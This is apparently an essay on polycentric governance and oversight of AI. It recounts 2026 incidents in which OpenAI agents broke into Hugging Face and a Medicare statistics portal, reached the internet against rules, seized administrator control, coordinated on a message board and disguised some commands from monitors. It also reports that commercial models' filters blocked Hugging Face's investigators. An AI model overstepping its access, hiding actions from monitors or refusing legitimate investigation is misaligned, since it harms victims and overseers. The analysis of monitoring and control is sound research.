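### Who watches, and what they may see

Developers know the most about their own systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, hold the records of how they trained each model and what it did in tests. They also know how much of their work they hand over to AI, and they have models they have never released.

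Outside evaluators work by invitation. One of the best known is METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is part of the government but has no more right to see a model than METR has. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that it will see a model before release or hear about incidents. If the institute thinks a model is less safe than its developer does, nobody has to act on the disagreement.

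Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to use the EU's AI Act to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company is still using for research or prototyping before release.

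California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also report certain incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The law's definition of an incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so a break-in at another company that hurt nobody might not count. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027.

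| Who watches | What the law entitles them to see | What they see in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Their own records | Whatever they log and have time to read |
| METR and other outside evaluators | Nothing | What a developer agrees to show them |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Some models before release, by agreement |
| European Commission | Documents, incident reports and models on the EU market | Too early to judge |
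| California | Safety plans, some incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Developers' accounts of themselves |
| Organisations that AI agents break into | Their own logs | Whatever their security staff notice |

Employees are another source, since they can describe things no outsider has asked about, but usually only after they have lost access to the records that would prove them. In October 2026, former OpenAI and Anthropic staff told the same Commons committee about the safety concerns that led them to leave, according to its announcement *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

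### Two break-ins in the summer of 2026

Two incidents showed how well these observers do. In both, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser) got into another organisation's computers during internal training or tests. Nobody at OpenAI had intended this.

The better-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July, but the first warning signs appeared in May, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

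| Date | Who noticed what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | In early July the leaders of incident response still did not grasp how much the message board mattered |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's internal network | Staff on call traced the activity to a test and advised that it need not stop |
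| 5 July | After an internal service crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator's control of it | OpenAI shut the service down, told its supplier about the flaw the next day and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by AI agents, without knowing whose they were | It had reported the break-in to law enforcement, and the next day OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
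| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI's staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered partly by luck that they were investigating the same break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

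Hugging Face noticed the attack through its own monitoring, which uses AI to separate real signals from daily noise. It then tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's staff switched to a model that anyone can download and ran it on their own computers. An outsider that relies on developers' models to investigate can therefore lose access to them during an incident.

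The other break-in took much longer to come to light. Early on 19 June Australian time (still 18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

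OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days after that record and 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's security team didn't see it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the email until nine days after OpenAI sent it.

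Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before warning people, but that he now thought it better to warn them with partial information. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the break-in without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

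### Two readings of the same events

Supporters of polycentric governance can cite the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had the duty to monitor its agents, the records of what they did and the power to stop them, which is most of what a single owner would have. Yet it didn't connect its agents with the attack until a separate company, monitoring for its own reasons, had announced it.

In the Medicare case, by contrast, the developer found the break-in and the victim noticed nothing. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI was searching its old records because of the Hugging Face case. One observer's discovery in July therefore led to another's in August, a useful form of mutual adjustment.

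A defender of single ownership can reply that nobody had all the evidence. Hugging Face had traces of an attack but couldn't identify the agents behind it, while OpenAI had records of the agents but hadn't recognised their target. Within OpenAI, the knowledge was scattered among a research team, the staff on call and the leaders of incident response. The company's remedy is to centralise its incident response, as a defender of single ownership would recommend.

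Both readings are fair, and together they support pooling more than they support either side. A shared register of break-ins would have helped in July only if OpenAI had also entered what its staff found on 27 June and 5 July, before anybody outside was hurt. The Commons committee lists the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses as one of ten gaps in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

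Pooled reports would also help estimate how many incidents everyone had missed. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of records. Suppose developers find 100 break-ins, victims separately find 20, and 16 are on both lists. The developers then found 80 per cent of the victims' cases. If those 100 are also 80 per cent of all break-ins, there were about 125 in total. The two lists contain 104 different break-ins, so both groups missed about 21.

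Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way. Making the estimate requires access to both lists, and the result is too low if developers and victims tend to miss the same quiet break-ins.

### What outside investigators saw

After the attack, OpenAI let three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

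OpenAI chose the dates to examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The outsiders could describe what the agents did, but they did not review how the company had handled its warnings.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also credits the company with inviting the investigators back when they found gaps in the data.

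This was far more than outsiders usually get, but it depended on an invitation. METR admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting anyone in next time, and says this affected its judgment about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its findings. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has in plane crash investigations, by law if necessary. METR has called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to a model's training and check whether the planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

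The investigators also had far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Hugging Face had used AI to spot and study the attack, and OpenAI was using its own models to search its old records. All three groups relied on similar technology to read the evidence, so they will tend to miss the same things if their models do.

The records may also be wrong. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

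### Why a slow change would look different

Unlike the two break-ins, a gradual loss of control may have neither a victim nor a date. Hugging Face had damaged systems to explain, and OpenAI's security team could search its records for agents that had reached a website they shouldn't have.

Suppose the benefits agency needs 50 caseworkers to decide 1,000 claims a week by hand. It hands the claims to an AI system and stops replacing caseworkers, a tenth of whom leave each year. The 30 or so who remain after five years could decide about 590 claims a week, and the ten who remain after 15 years could decide about 200. The AI system may have decided every claim correctly and followed every rule, so that no claimant has a complaint and no monitoring tool has raised an alert. There was also no particular day when the agency lost the ability to go back to deciding all the claims itself.

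The break-ins also came from agents getting around controls, which is active loss of control. We can learn little from them about passive loss, where people stop using controls that still work. We also know only about the incidents that somebody found, so they are a poor guide to how often observers notice even active loss.

For eight weeks, OpenAI's staff saw signs of the same problem and treated each as a separate technical fault. Boin and colleagues describe much the same pattern in creeping crises. OpenAI had all the records and only had to connect events weeks apart. People spread across thousands of organisations would find it much harder to connect the signs of a change that took fifteen years.

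### Three slow indicators

Anyone watching for a gradual loss of control would want to track at least three things: how much AI research is led by AI systems, how well people can read the systems' reasoning, and how far people can still reverse the decisions they have handed over.

The share of research done by AI matters because people may be unable to check AI systems designed by other AI systems. In a letter to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned that developers are increasingly using AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's view that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, the institute also warned that signs of such a process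 might appear only once it had begun.

Only the developers know who or what wrote their code and chose their experiments. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in about 60 per cent of their work, roughly twice as much as a year earlier. Most thought they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. Such impressions can be badly wrong. In a METR trial that year, 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer. The tools have improved much since, but the trial shows why asking staff is a weak way to measure how much of the work AI does.

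Counting projects instead of opinions would be better, but a developer would still do the counting and decide what counts as leading a project. The result could be biased in either direction, because a high share may impress investors and a low one may reassure regulators.

The second indicator exists because many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people or other models can check those steps for signs of trouble. This works only while the steps reflect how the model reaches its answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers put hints in test questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

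That summer more than 40 researchers from developers, universities, the AI Security Institute and elsewhere called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity. They asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is and publish the results. Outsiders can't easily repeat the measurement, because developers often show users only a summary of the reasoning to protect trade secrets. OpenAI, also to protect trade secrets, let METR publish no more than thirty passages of its agents' raw reasoning.

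Developers have hardly any information about the third indicator, which is how far people can still reverse a decision. That depends on the benefits agency's caseworkers, the supermarket chain's buyers and the army's crews. An agency could measure it by switching off its AI system for a day and counting the claims its staff decide, much as hospitals practise working on paper in case their computers fail. Nobody collects such figures across organisations, and most organisations have no reason to produce them.

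Outside bodies are best at measuring what AI systems can do. The AI Security Institute tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. That length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling every five months or less, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. These measurements show how much work people could hand over to AI, but not how much they have handed over or could take back.

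Developers measure themselves on the first two indicators, and hardly anyone measures the third. Unlike bank capital, none of the three has a common formula that a supervisor could use to check the result.

The AI Security Institute's letter is the best evidence that an outside body can still notice a slow trend. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee it. The prime minister published the letter and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. But according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he had also asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research. He had to ask the developers even though his government had a respected testing institute, and their answers concerned AI laboratories rather than benefits agencies.

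### Whether these observers form a polycentric system

The observers are formally independent. OpenAI, the European Commission, METR and Hugging Face cannot give one another orders, though the Commission can enforce the AI Act against a developer.

Observers pass the test of mutual adjustment when there is an incident. The Hugging Face announcement led OpenAI to search its records, the Medicare email led the Australian government to set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and both incidents added to pressure for new laws in Britain. But they can respond only to what they hear about. If the benefits agency loses its last caseworkers, the Commission and METR won't know, and neither will other agencies about to make the same choice.

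Shared rules are the weakest part of the arrangement. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (September 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had to ask a minister which reporting requirements applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Australia had no reporting rule for such incidents when OpenAI found the Medicare break-in. A company that operates in California, the EU, Britain and Australia therefore faces different definitions and deadlines, or none. For gradual loss of control, the arrangement is closer to fragmentation than to polycentric governance.

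### Boundaries

Ostrom's first design principle is that everyone knows who may use a resource and what its limits are. Only a handful of companies can build the most capable models, and laws identify them by the computing power used in training. That part of the boundary is about as clear as the list of well owners in the West Basin.

It is much less clear where a model's use ends. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings. In the first, a single organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations agree on rules for a shared system. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where there is no central authority and governance, if it exists, is polycentric. At each step, controls move further from the organisation's reach, and some risks fall to no existing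 body. These are the risks that need somebody with residual responsibility.

Laws also tend to cover AI systems only from release. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites a survey of AI rules which found that regulators concentrate on systems already in use. Both break-ins happened earlier, during internal work, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. An observer who waits for release would also miss most of what the research indicator is meant to show.

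### Monitors who answer to those affected

In the irrigation systems and forests that Ostrom studied, the monitors were users themselves or answered to users. A farmer who patrols a canal loses water if he misses a thief. The staff who watch OpenAI's agents answer to OpenAI, and METR depends on developers' goodwill for access. The AI Security Institute answers to ministers, and through them to voters, but has no right to demand access. People with Medicare records had no one acting for them who could see what the agent was doing.

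Hugging Face came closest to Ostrom's model, because it was watching its own property and would bear the loss. Victims are good at monitoring for break-ins for that reason, but they are less useful for detecting slow change. The agency that lets its caseworkers go saves money every year, so it has little reason to look for what it has lost. Its claimants would suffer if the AI system failed, but they can't see how many caseworkers remain.

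The Australian inquiry's early advice, sent to the prime minister in October, would partly close this gap. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). These experts could check how much research AI systems lead and how readable the systems' reasoning is, without relying on the company's own count. They would not monitor the benefits agency. Governments could do that more cheaply by having public auditors, who already inspect agencies' accounts, ask each year how much work the staff could still do by hand.

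### Penalties that start low

Ostrom found that lasting arrangements punish a first offence lightly and repeated ones more heavily. A small fine shows everyone that somebody is checking, without driving away a person who made one mistake. For AI, these light penalties for first offences are mostly missing. OpenAI's delay over Medicare brought a public rebuke, an apology and a government review of whether the company had broken any existing law.

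The Commons committee wants a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could demand independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service. These powers rise in severity, but most are too harsh a response to a company reporting an incident three weeks late. A regulator with only harsh penalties may be reluctant to use them, and developers will know this.

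Britain also plans to make essential services such as hospitals and water companies report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours, but they can report only the attacks they notice. A similar rule in Australia would not have helped with the Medicare break-in until OpenAI's email arrived.

A duty on developers to report incidents would have to avoid discouraging them from looking. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching old records, and if every discovery brought a large fine, companies would save money by not searching. Regulators could instead penalise late notice, counting from the day a company finds an incident. In the Medicare case, that day was no later than 12 August. But a company that never searches its records might never face a deadline, so the rule would also need a duty to search, and somebody with the right to check that the company had done it.

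## Whether the centres stay independent and able to act

When a danger develops slowly, centres of decision-making have to keep watching and correcting one another for decades. McGinnis compares polycentric governance to a bicycle, which is easier to balance while it is moving. He and the Ostroms also described many ways polycentric governance can fail.

### What the Ostroms expected to go wrong

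In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom listed the failures of people who govern a resource by themselves. Some groups never organise, and others try and fail. A local boss may write the rules for his own benefit, which she called a local tyranny. A community may stop experimenting, exclude people because of their ethnicity, or lack the scientific knowledge to understand what is happening to its fishery. Larger units can make up for much of this with courts and scientific surveys, which was one of her reasons for combining them with small ones. But this depends on the larger units being willing to help. The US Supreme Court accepted racial segregation in 1896 and did not rule against it in public schools until 1954.

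Vincent Ostrom worried more about the time and effort polycentric governance takes. Bodies that can block one another may reach a stalemate or take years to decide, and citizens have to learn which of many bodies does what. He thought protection against a central government's mistakes was worth these drawbacks. That tradeoff looks worse when the danger grows during the delay.

Citizens may also lose the ability to act for themselves. McGinnis warns that if officials do all the coordinating, groups come to depend on them and forget how to organise. He reports that Vincent Ostrom had similar doubts about people who increasingly rely on public assistance. Neither measured this effect, and Denmark has both a generous welfare state and a great many voluntary associations.

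### How small repairs let pressure build

In 2020 McGinnis, Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel used theories of institutions to work out how a polycentric system can decay through its own normal operation. In one pattern, people choose small fixes over large reforms because the fixes are easier. Those who benefit from the fixes then gain the power to veto bigger changes, while pressures slowly build up unnoticed.

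Suppose several towns lie along a river that floods. After a flood, each town adds half a metre to its wall, which costs far less than moving houses off the low ground. People build more houses behind the higher walls, and the owners win seats on the flood board and vote against any plan to move. The walls also keep the river from spreading its silt over the fields, so the river bed rises by a centimetre a year. Nobody worries, because the walls hold every spring. After 50 years, the bed has risen half a metre, which cancels the protection from the extra wall height. Far more houses can now flood, though no town has broken a rule.

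McGinnis's 2011 paper suggests that the cost of setting up a new body limits how much harm a group will put up with. A group that loses more than that cost has a reason to organise and resist, so in a working polycentric system nobody can impose a larger loss on it for long. Officials can lower the cost, for instance by making it easier to bring a joint lawsuit. But more bodies cost more to run, and 20 towns could form over a million groupings, so no society can afford a body for every purpose.

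This protects people poorly against slow change. If S is $50,000 and a group loses $10,000 from each of eight apparently unrelated decisions, no single decision is worth fighting. The group has lost $80,000 and will organise only if somebody adds up the losses.

Centres also tend to become alike. A senior official who settles a dispute between two regions has to learn two sets of rules, and would find one set much easier. Companies that trade across borders also want one set of rules. Local officials who know the old rules and residents who like them resist, but they have to win the argument every time it comes up. McGinnis describes six extremes that a system can reach if such pressures go unopposed.

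| Extreme | How a system gets there | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Warlordism | Local authorities command more force than anybody above them | Shared rules |
| Totalitarian rule | The highest authority captures force, production and culture | Independent centres |
| The nanny state | A government meets so many needs that people neglect other organisations | The habit of self-government |
| Uniformity | Global trade and universal principles override local practices | Different solutions to compare |
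| Rule by experts | Leaders rely too heavily on technical advice | A hearing for the public's other concerns |
| Intolerance | Frightened communities put up barriers against outsiders | Mutual adjustment |

He concedes that the list may seem melodramatic, and it doesn't show how often polycentric systems end in any of these ways. The 2020 patterns likewise come from theory, and McGinnis, Baldwin and Thiel say direct evidence of how polycentric systems perform is scarce. Baldwin and colleagues have since proposed a framework for following a system's results and the changes they lead to over time, but researchers still have to carry out the long studies. In the Ostrom Workshop's *PG sustainability and distributed stewardship*, McGinnis says his colleagues have relied too much on order emerging automatically. He wants them to study how everyone involved keeps a system going or wears it down.

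### Who holds the power

Tiffany Morrison and colleagues argued in 2019 that research on polycentric governance had treated power as a black box. They distinguished three kinds of power. The first comes from the formal design, such as a ministry's right to refuse a permit, and is the only kind an organisation chart shows. The second belongs to the people who carry out the rules, such as an inspector who chooses which farms to visit. The third is the power to frame an issue, for instance by persuading people that a dying reef is a problem for tourism rather than farming.

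Morrison had earlier studied the Great Barrier Reef, where Australian and international bodies built a dense set of governance arrangements between 1975 and 2011. From 2005, political and economic changes began to undermine these arrangements, although their structure stayed stable. She concluded that growing complexity can hide a loss of effectiveness. This is one of the few long-term studies of a polycentric system, and it covers a slow threat, but it is a single case.

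Flint, Michigan, lost its independence more abruptly. In 2011 the state's governor put the city under an emergency manager, who took over the powers of its elected mayor and council. In April 2014 the city switched its water supply to the Flint River to save money. Nobody treated the water to stop it corroding the pipes, and lead from them got into people's tap water. State officials insisted that the water was safe, and the federal environment agency was slow to overrule them even after one of its experts warned of the problem. An engineer from Virginia Tech and a local paediatrician published evidence of the lead, and the city returned to its old supply in October 2015.

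The formal structure didn't determine what happened in Flint, since New York City works under the same federal water laws and has long been a model for other cities. Flint's official centres failed together because each deferred to another. The people who corrected them could test water or read children's blood results without asking the state, and enough residents were angry to make the findings matter.

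### Why institutions have needed people

Warlords and negligent officials alike depend on other people to work, fight and pay taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end this dependence. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need human labour and thought.
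3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one can spread.
6. If people lose enough influence, they can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may struggle even to survive.

Labour receives about 60 per cent of American national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Shops sell what people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work, the money goes elsewhere. This change can start early, because firms and students stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. The resulting shortage of skilled people gives firms another reason to use AI.

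Governments also need taxpayers. A general strike threatens most of the budget if people's wages and spending supply 80% of revenue, but only 15% of it if AI companies later supply the other 85%. Rulers need soldiers and police too, who can refuse orders, while automated forces might not. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup planned for Soviet special forces to storm the Russian parliament, but the forces did not do so and the coup collapsed.

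Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems could preserve and spread such a belief however much it harmed people.

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives three reasons to doubt that the economy, the state and culture will keep each other in check. Their influence on each other can do harm as well as good, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. The incentives to adopt AI affect every system at the same time, so none is sure to keep working well enough to correct the others. A remedy in one system may also just move the problem to another. If a state taxes AI companies and supports everybody who has lost work, people escape poverty but depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

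This last difficulty affects one of the obvious remedies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* traces a route from widespread AI use to job losses and then to people being unable to afford basic needs. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. The state is the most likely candidate to pay for that and decide who gets what.

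### How well the argument holds up

The closest real examples are states that get most of their income from oil. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on these "rentier states", which can buy the loyalty of elites and soldiers and give less attention to everyone else. The wider evidence on oil and democracy is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic, but in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to cause dictatorship. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state may keep institutions it built when it needed taxpayers.

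Pensioners are another awkward case for the argument. Most do no paid work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them because they vote. So people can have influence without supplying labour, at least when voting still works, but votes might lose their force if almost nobody worked. Pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and even the richest oil state needs people to run its ministries and prisons. No state has ever been able to do without people, so we can't know from history how such a state would behave.

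In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the comparison with oil and propose spreading capable AI widely, so that ordinary people stay economically useful and hard to ignore. This remedy would be familiar to supporters of polycentric governance, but it works only if a person with an AI system remains more useful than the AI system alone.

If the argument is right, most of the mechanisms the Ostroms relied on would weaken. Towns compete for residents because residents pay taxes, but a town that gets most of its income from a data centre loses little when a family moves away. Caseworkers can threaten to strike only while the benefits agency needs them to decide claims. A town engineer's knowledge of which streets flood disappears when the engineer retires and nobody takes the job. And if every town buys the same system, residents have no different results to compare.

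An agency that cannot process a claim without its supplier's software depends on that supplier, even if it is independent of the ministry next door. An observer might well miss this and count the town, the union and the agency as independent, because all of them could still formally exist and would take no orders from one another.

### Overseers that use the same models

Regulators, auditors and journalists increasingly need AI to get through the amount of material that AI produces, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did. If they all use models with the same fault, they fail together (a common-cause failure), and having several overseers helps much less than it seems to.

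Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models in 2025. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Independent guesses among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. These studies used test questions and job applications, so they don't show how often two auditors would overlook the same failing agency, but they make it unsafe to assume that models from two suppliers give independent opinions.

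*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers an extreme case, where people give a limited role in government to an AI system far more capable than themselves. Rost sets six requirements for such an authority, including that people can hold it to account, contest its decisions and shut it down. The AI system fails four of the six for structural reasons. When one check on a central bank or a court fails, another can still work, but the checks on this kind of AI authority weaken together because they all need people who can judge its work. Rost's case is hypothetical, but auditors, judges and reporters would have a milder version of the same problem if they all needed AI to understand what another AI system had done.

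A partial remedy is to keep some checks that use no AI. Suppose the benefits agency's system wrongly rejects 2 per cent of claims. If an auditor picks 150 claims at random and has people work through each by hand, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent. This costs little and works even if every available model makes the same mistake, but the auditor needs people who still know how to decide a claim.

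### Why the centres may hold out

Jedlička thinks people will push back well before they lose their influence. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He admits that the direct effects of these protests were often short-lived, but expects today's workers to organise better because many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the strike worked because the studios still needed writers.

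Germany is a better example of people reversing a change that appeared to work. About two million Germans voted on electronic machines in the 2005 federal election. A father and son challenged the result, and in 2009 the Constitutional Court ruled against the machines, although it had no evidence that they had miscounted. The court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge, and Germans went back to paper. Two citizens and a court did what a single owner of the problem might have done. However, they had a clear constitutional principle to rely on, and anyone can learn to count paper ballots in an evening.

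Jedlička also objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. He expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt it at different speeds, because Europe has stricter law and stronger protection for workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, and the United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures. If he is right, slower countries will keep skills that faster ones lose, and can learn from the faster ones' mistakes. But tight control by a ruling party doesn't give the public control, since a government can slow the spread of AI among companies while using it to reduce its own need for officials and police.

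Differences between centres can also disappear. The United States once had more than twenty railway gauges, and Jedlička describes how the Union's victory in the Civil War helped to make one of them standard. He uses the example to show that politics steers technology, but it also shows how members of a network gain an advantage over those who stay different. AI systems that trade with each other could similarly disadvantage a supplier that insists on talking to a person.

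Some centres could still choose to use less AI. Imagine two countries with equal economies, one of which limits AI and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other grows by 5 per cent. After 24 years the cautious country's economy is half the size of the other's, though its people are 60 per cent richer than they were (if the population stays the same). But if both countries spend the same share of their income on weapons, the faster-growing one now spends twice as much, so limiting AI is harder for an army than for a library or a court.

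Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, hopes that competition could also spread good rules. In his model, firms whose rules make people and AI systems cooperate do better and gain influence, so rules like Ostrom's can evolve as well as be designed. These rules keep AI working towards the firm's goals. They would help the supermarket chain stop its pricing system from wasting money, but they give the chain no reason to keep human buyers if it makes more profit without them.

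In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the change will come quickly. They argue that organisations take decades to absorb a powerful technology, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. Rapid progress in AI models doesn't refute this, because a hospital or a ministry changes much more slowly than a model does. Slow change gives people time to respond, but the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe is also slow. Whether people keep control therefore depends less on speed than on whether the work of controlling AI involves real decisions.

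A single owner would face the same pressures. It would need people who understand AI, a budget from a state that may come to depend on AI companies, and models to help it read the evidence. If its judgement got worse, other bodies might be unable to correct it, whereas in Flint a university and a hospital could do so from outside. But a single owner with enough power could require every supermarket, agency and army to keep people who can take over from AI, so that nobody would gain an advantage by letting them go. Separate centres would find this hard because, even if they agreed on the same rule, each would need to trust its rivals to keep it.

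## Whether many centres could act together in time

A rule requiring every organisation to keep people who can take over from AI would need somebody with the power to enforce it. But one organisation or government acting alone could carry out many other responses to a gradual loss of control.

### Which responses need everyone

If the benefits agency finds it can no longer decide claims by hand, it can hire and train caseworkers regardless of what other agencies do. OpenAI likewise needed nobody's permission to shut down the internal service that its agents had taken over. Finding a good repair is a best-shot effort, because one hospital that works out how to keep its staff in practice can tell all the others. Independent centres are well suited to this, provided they know that something is wrong and have the means to fix it.

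Limiting the use of AI in one sector requires more centres to act. Suppose ten benefits agencies each decide 1,000 claims a week with software from the same supplier, and 4,000 of the 10,000 claims are too urgent to wait if the software fails. Suppose also that a rule requires each agency to keep enough caseworkers to decide 600 claims a week. If agencies can share the work, seven that follow the rule can handle the urgent claims, but six can't. This is a threshold effort, so up to three agencies could ignore the rule without causing a disaster. One government can make such a rule for its own agencies and for supermarkets, which compete mainly with other chains in the same country. But it can't bind a rival's army, and its own army may lose a battle while it waits for a person to approve each decision.

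Slowing the development of the most capable models can be a weakest-link effort, but even then not every developer has to join on the first day. If the leaders stop when the nearest outsider is eight months behind, the outsider will need about eight months to catch up, or less if it can copy their work. The leaders' pause gives that much time, and more only if the outsider joins them.

| Response | Kind of effort | Who has to take part |
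|---|---|---|
| Repairing one system | Best shot for finding the method | The organisation that runs the system |
| Keeping enough human staff in one sector | Threshold | Most organisations in the sector |
| Keeping people in charge of military decisions | Weakest link | Every rival army |
| Slowing development everywhere | Weakest link | Every developer at or near the frontier |

Slowing development would not be enough by itself, because the benefits agency could keep replacing caseworkers with the models it already has. People would need to use the pause to set limits on how models are used.

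### Eight developers and one limit

Suppose eight developers agree not to train models beyond a certain level, and each has a 0.95 probability of keeping to the limit for a year. If their choices are independent, the probability that all eight keep to it is 0.95⁸, or 0.66. If each developer's probability is only 0.8, the figure falls to 0.17. Even with the more reliable developers, the probability that the limit holds for three years is 0.66³, or about 0.29.

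The developers' choices are not independent. A developer that sees a rival break the limit has more reason to break it too, and a new law or a frightening accident affects all eight at once. Suppose that conditions favour restraint in half of all years, and that each developer then keeps to the limit with a probability of 0.99. In the other years, the probability is 0.61. The average is still 0.8, but all eight now keep to the limit 47 per cent of the time, instead of the 17 per cent expected if their choices were independent. Nearly all the successes come in the favourable years, when the chance is 92 per cent, compared with 2 per cent in the others.

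Improving the conditions all developers share therefore matters more than winning promises from each one. A law that binds all eight, or inspections that let each see what the others are doing, could turn a bad year into a good one.

### How fast the time runs out

If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, it doubles three times during a year of negotiation. Systems that could complete one-hour tasks when the talks began would be followed by systems that could complete eight-hour tasks by the end.

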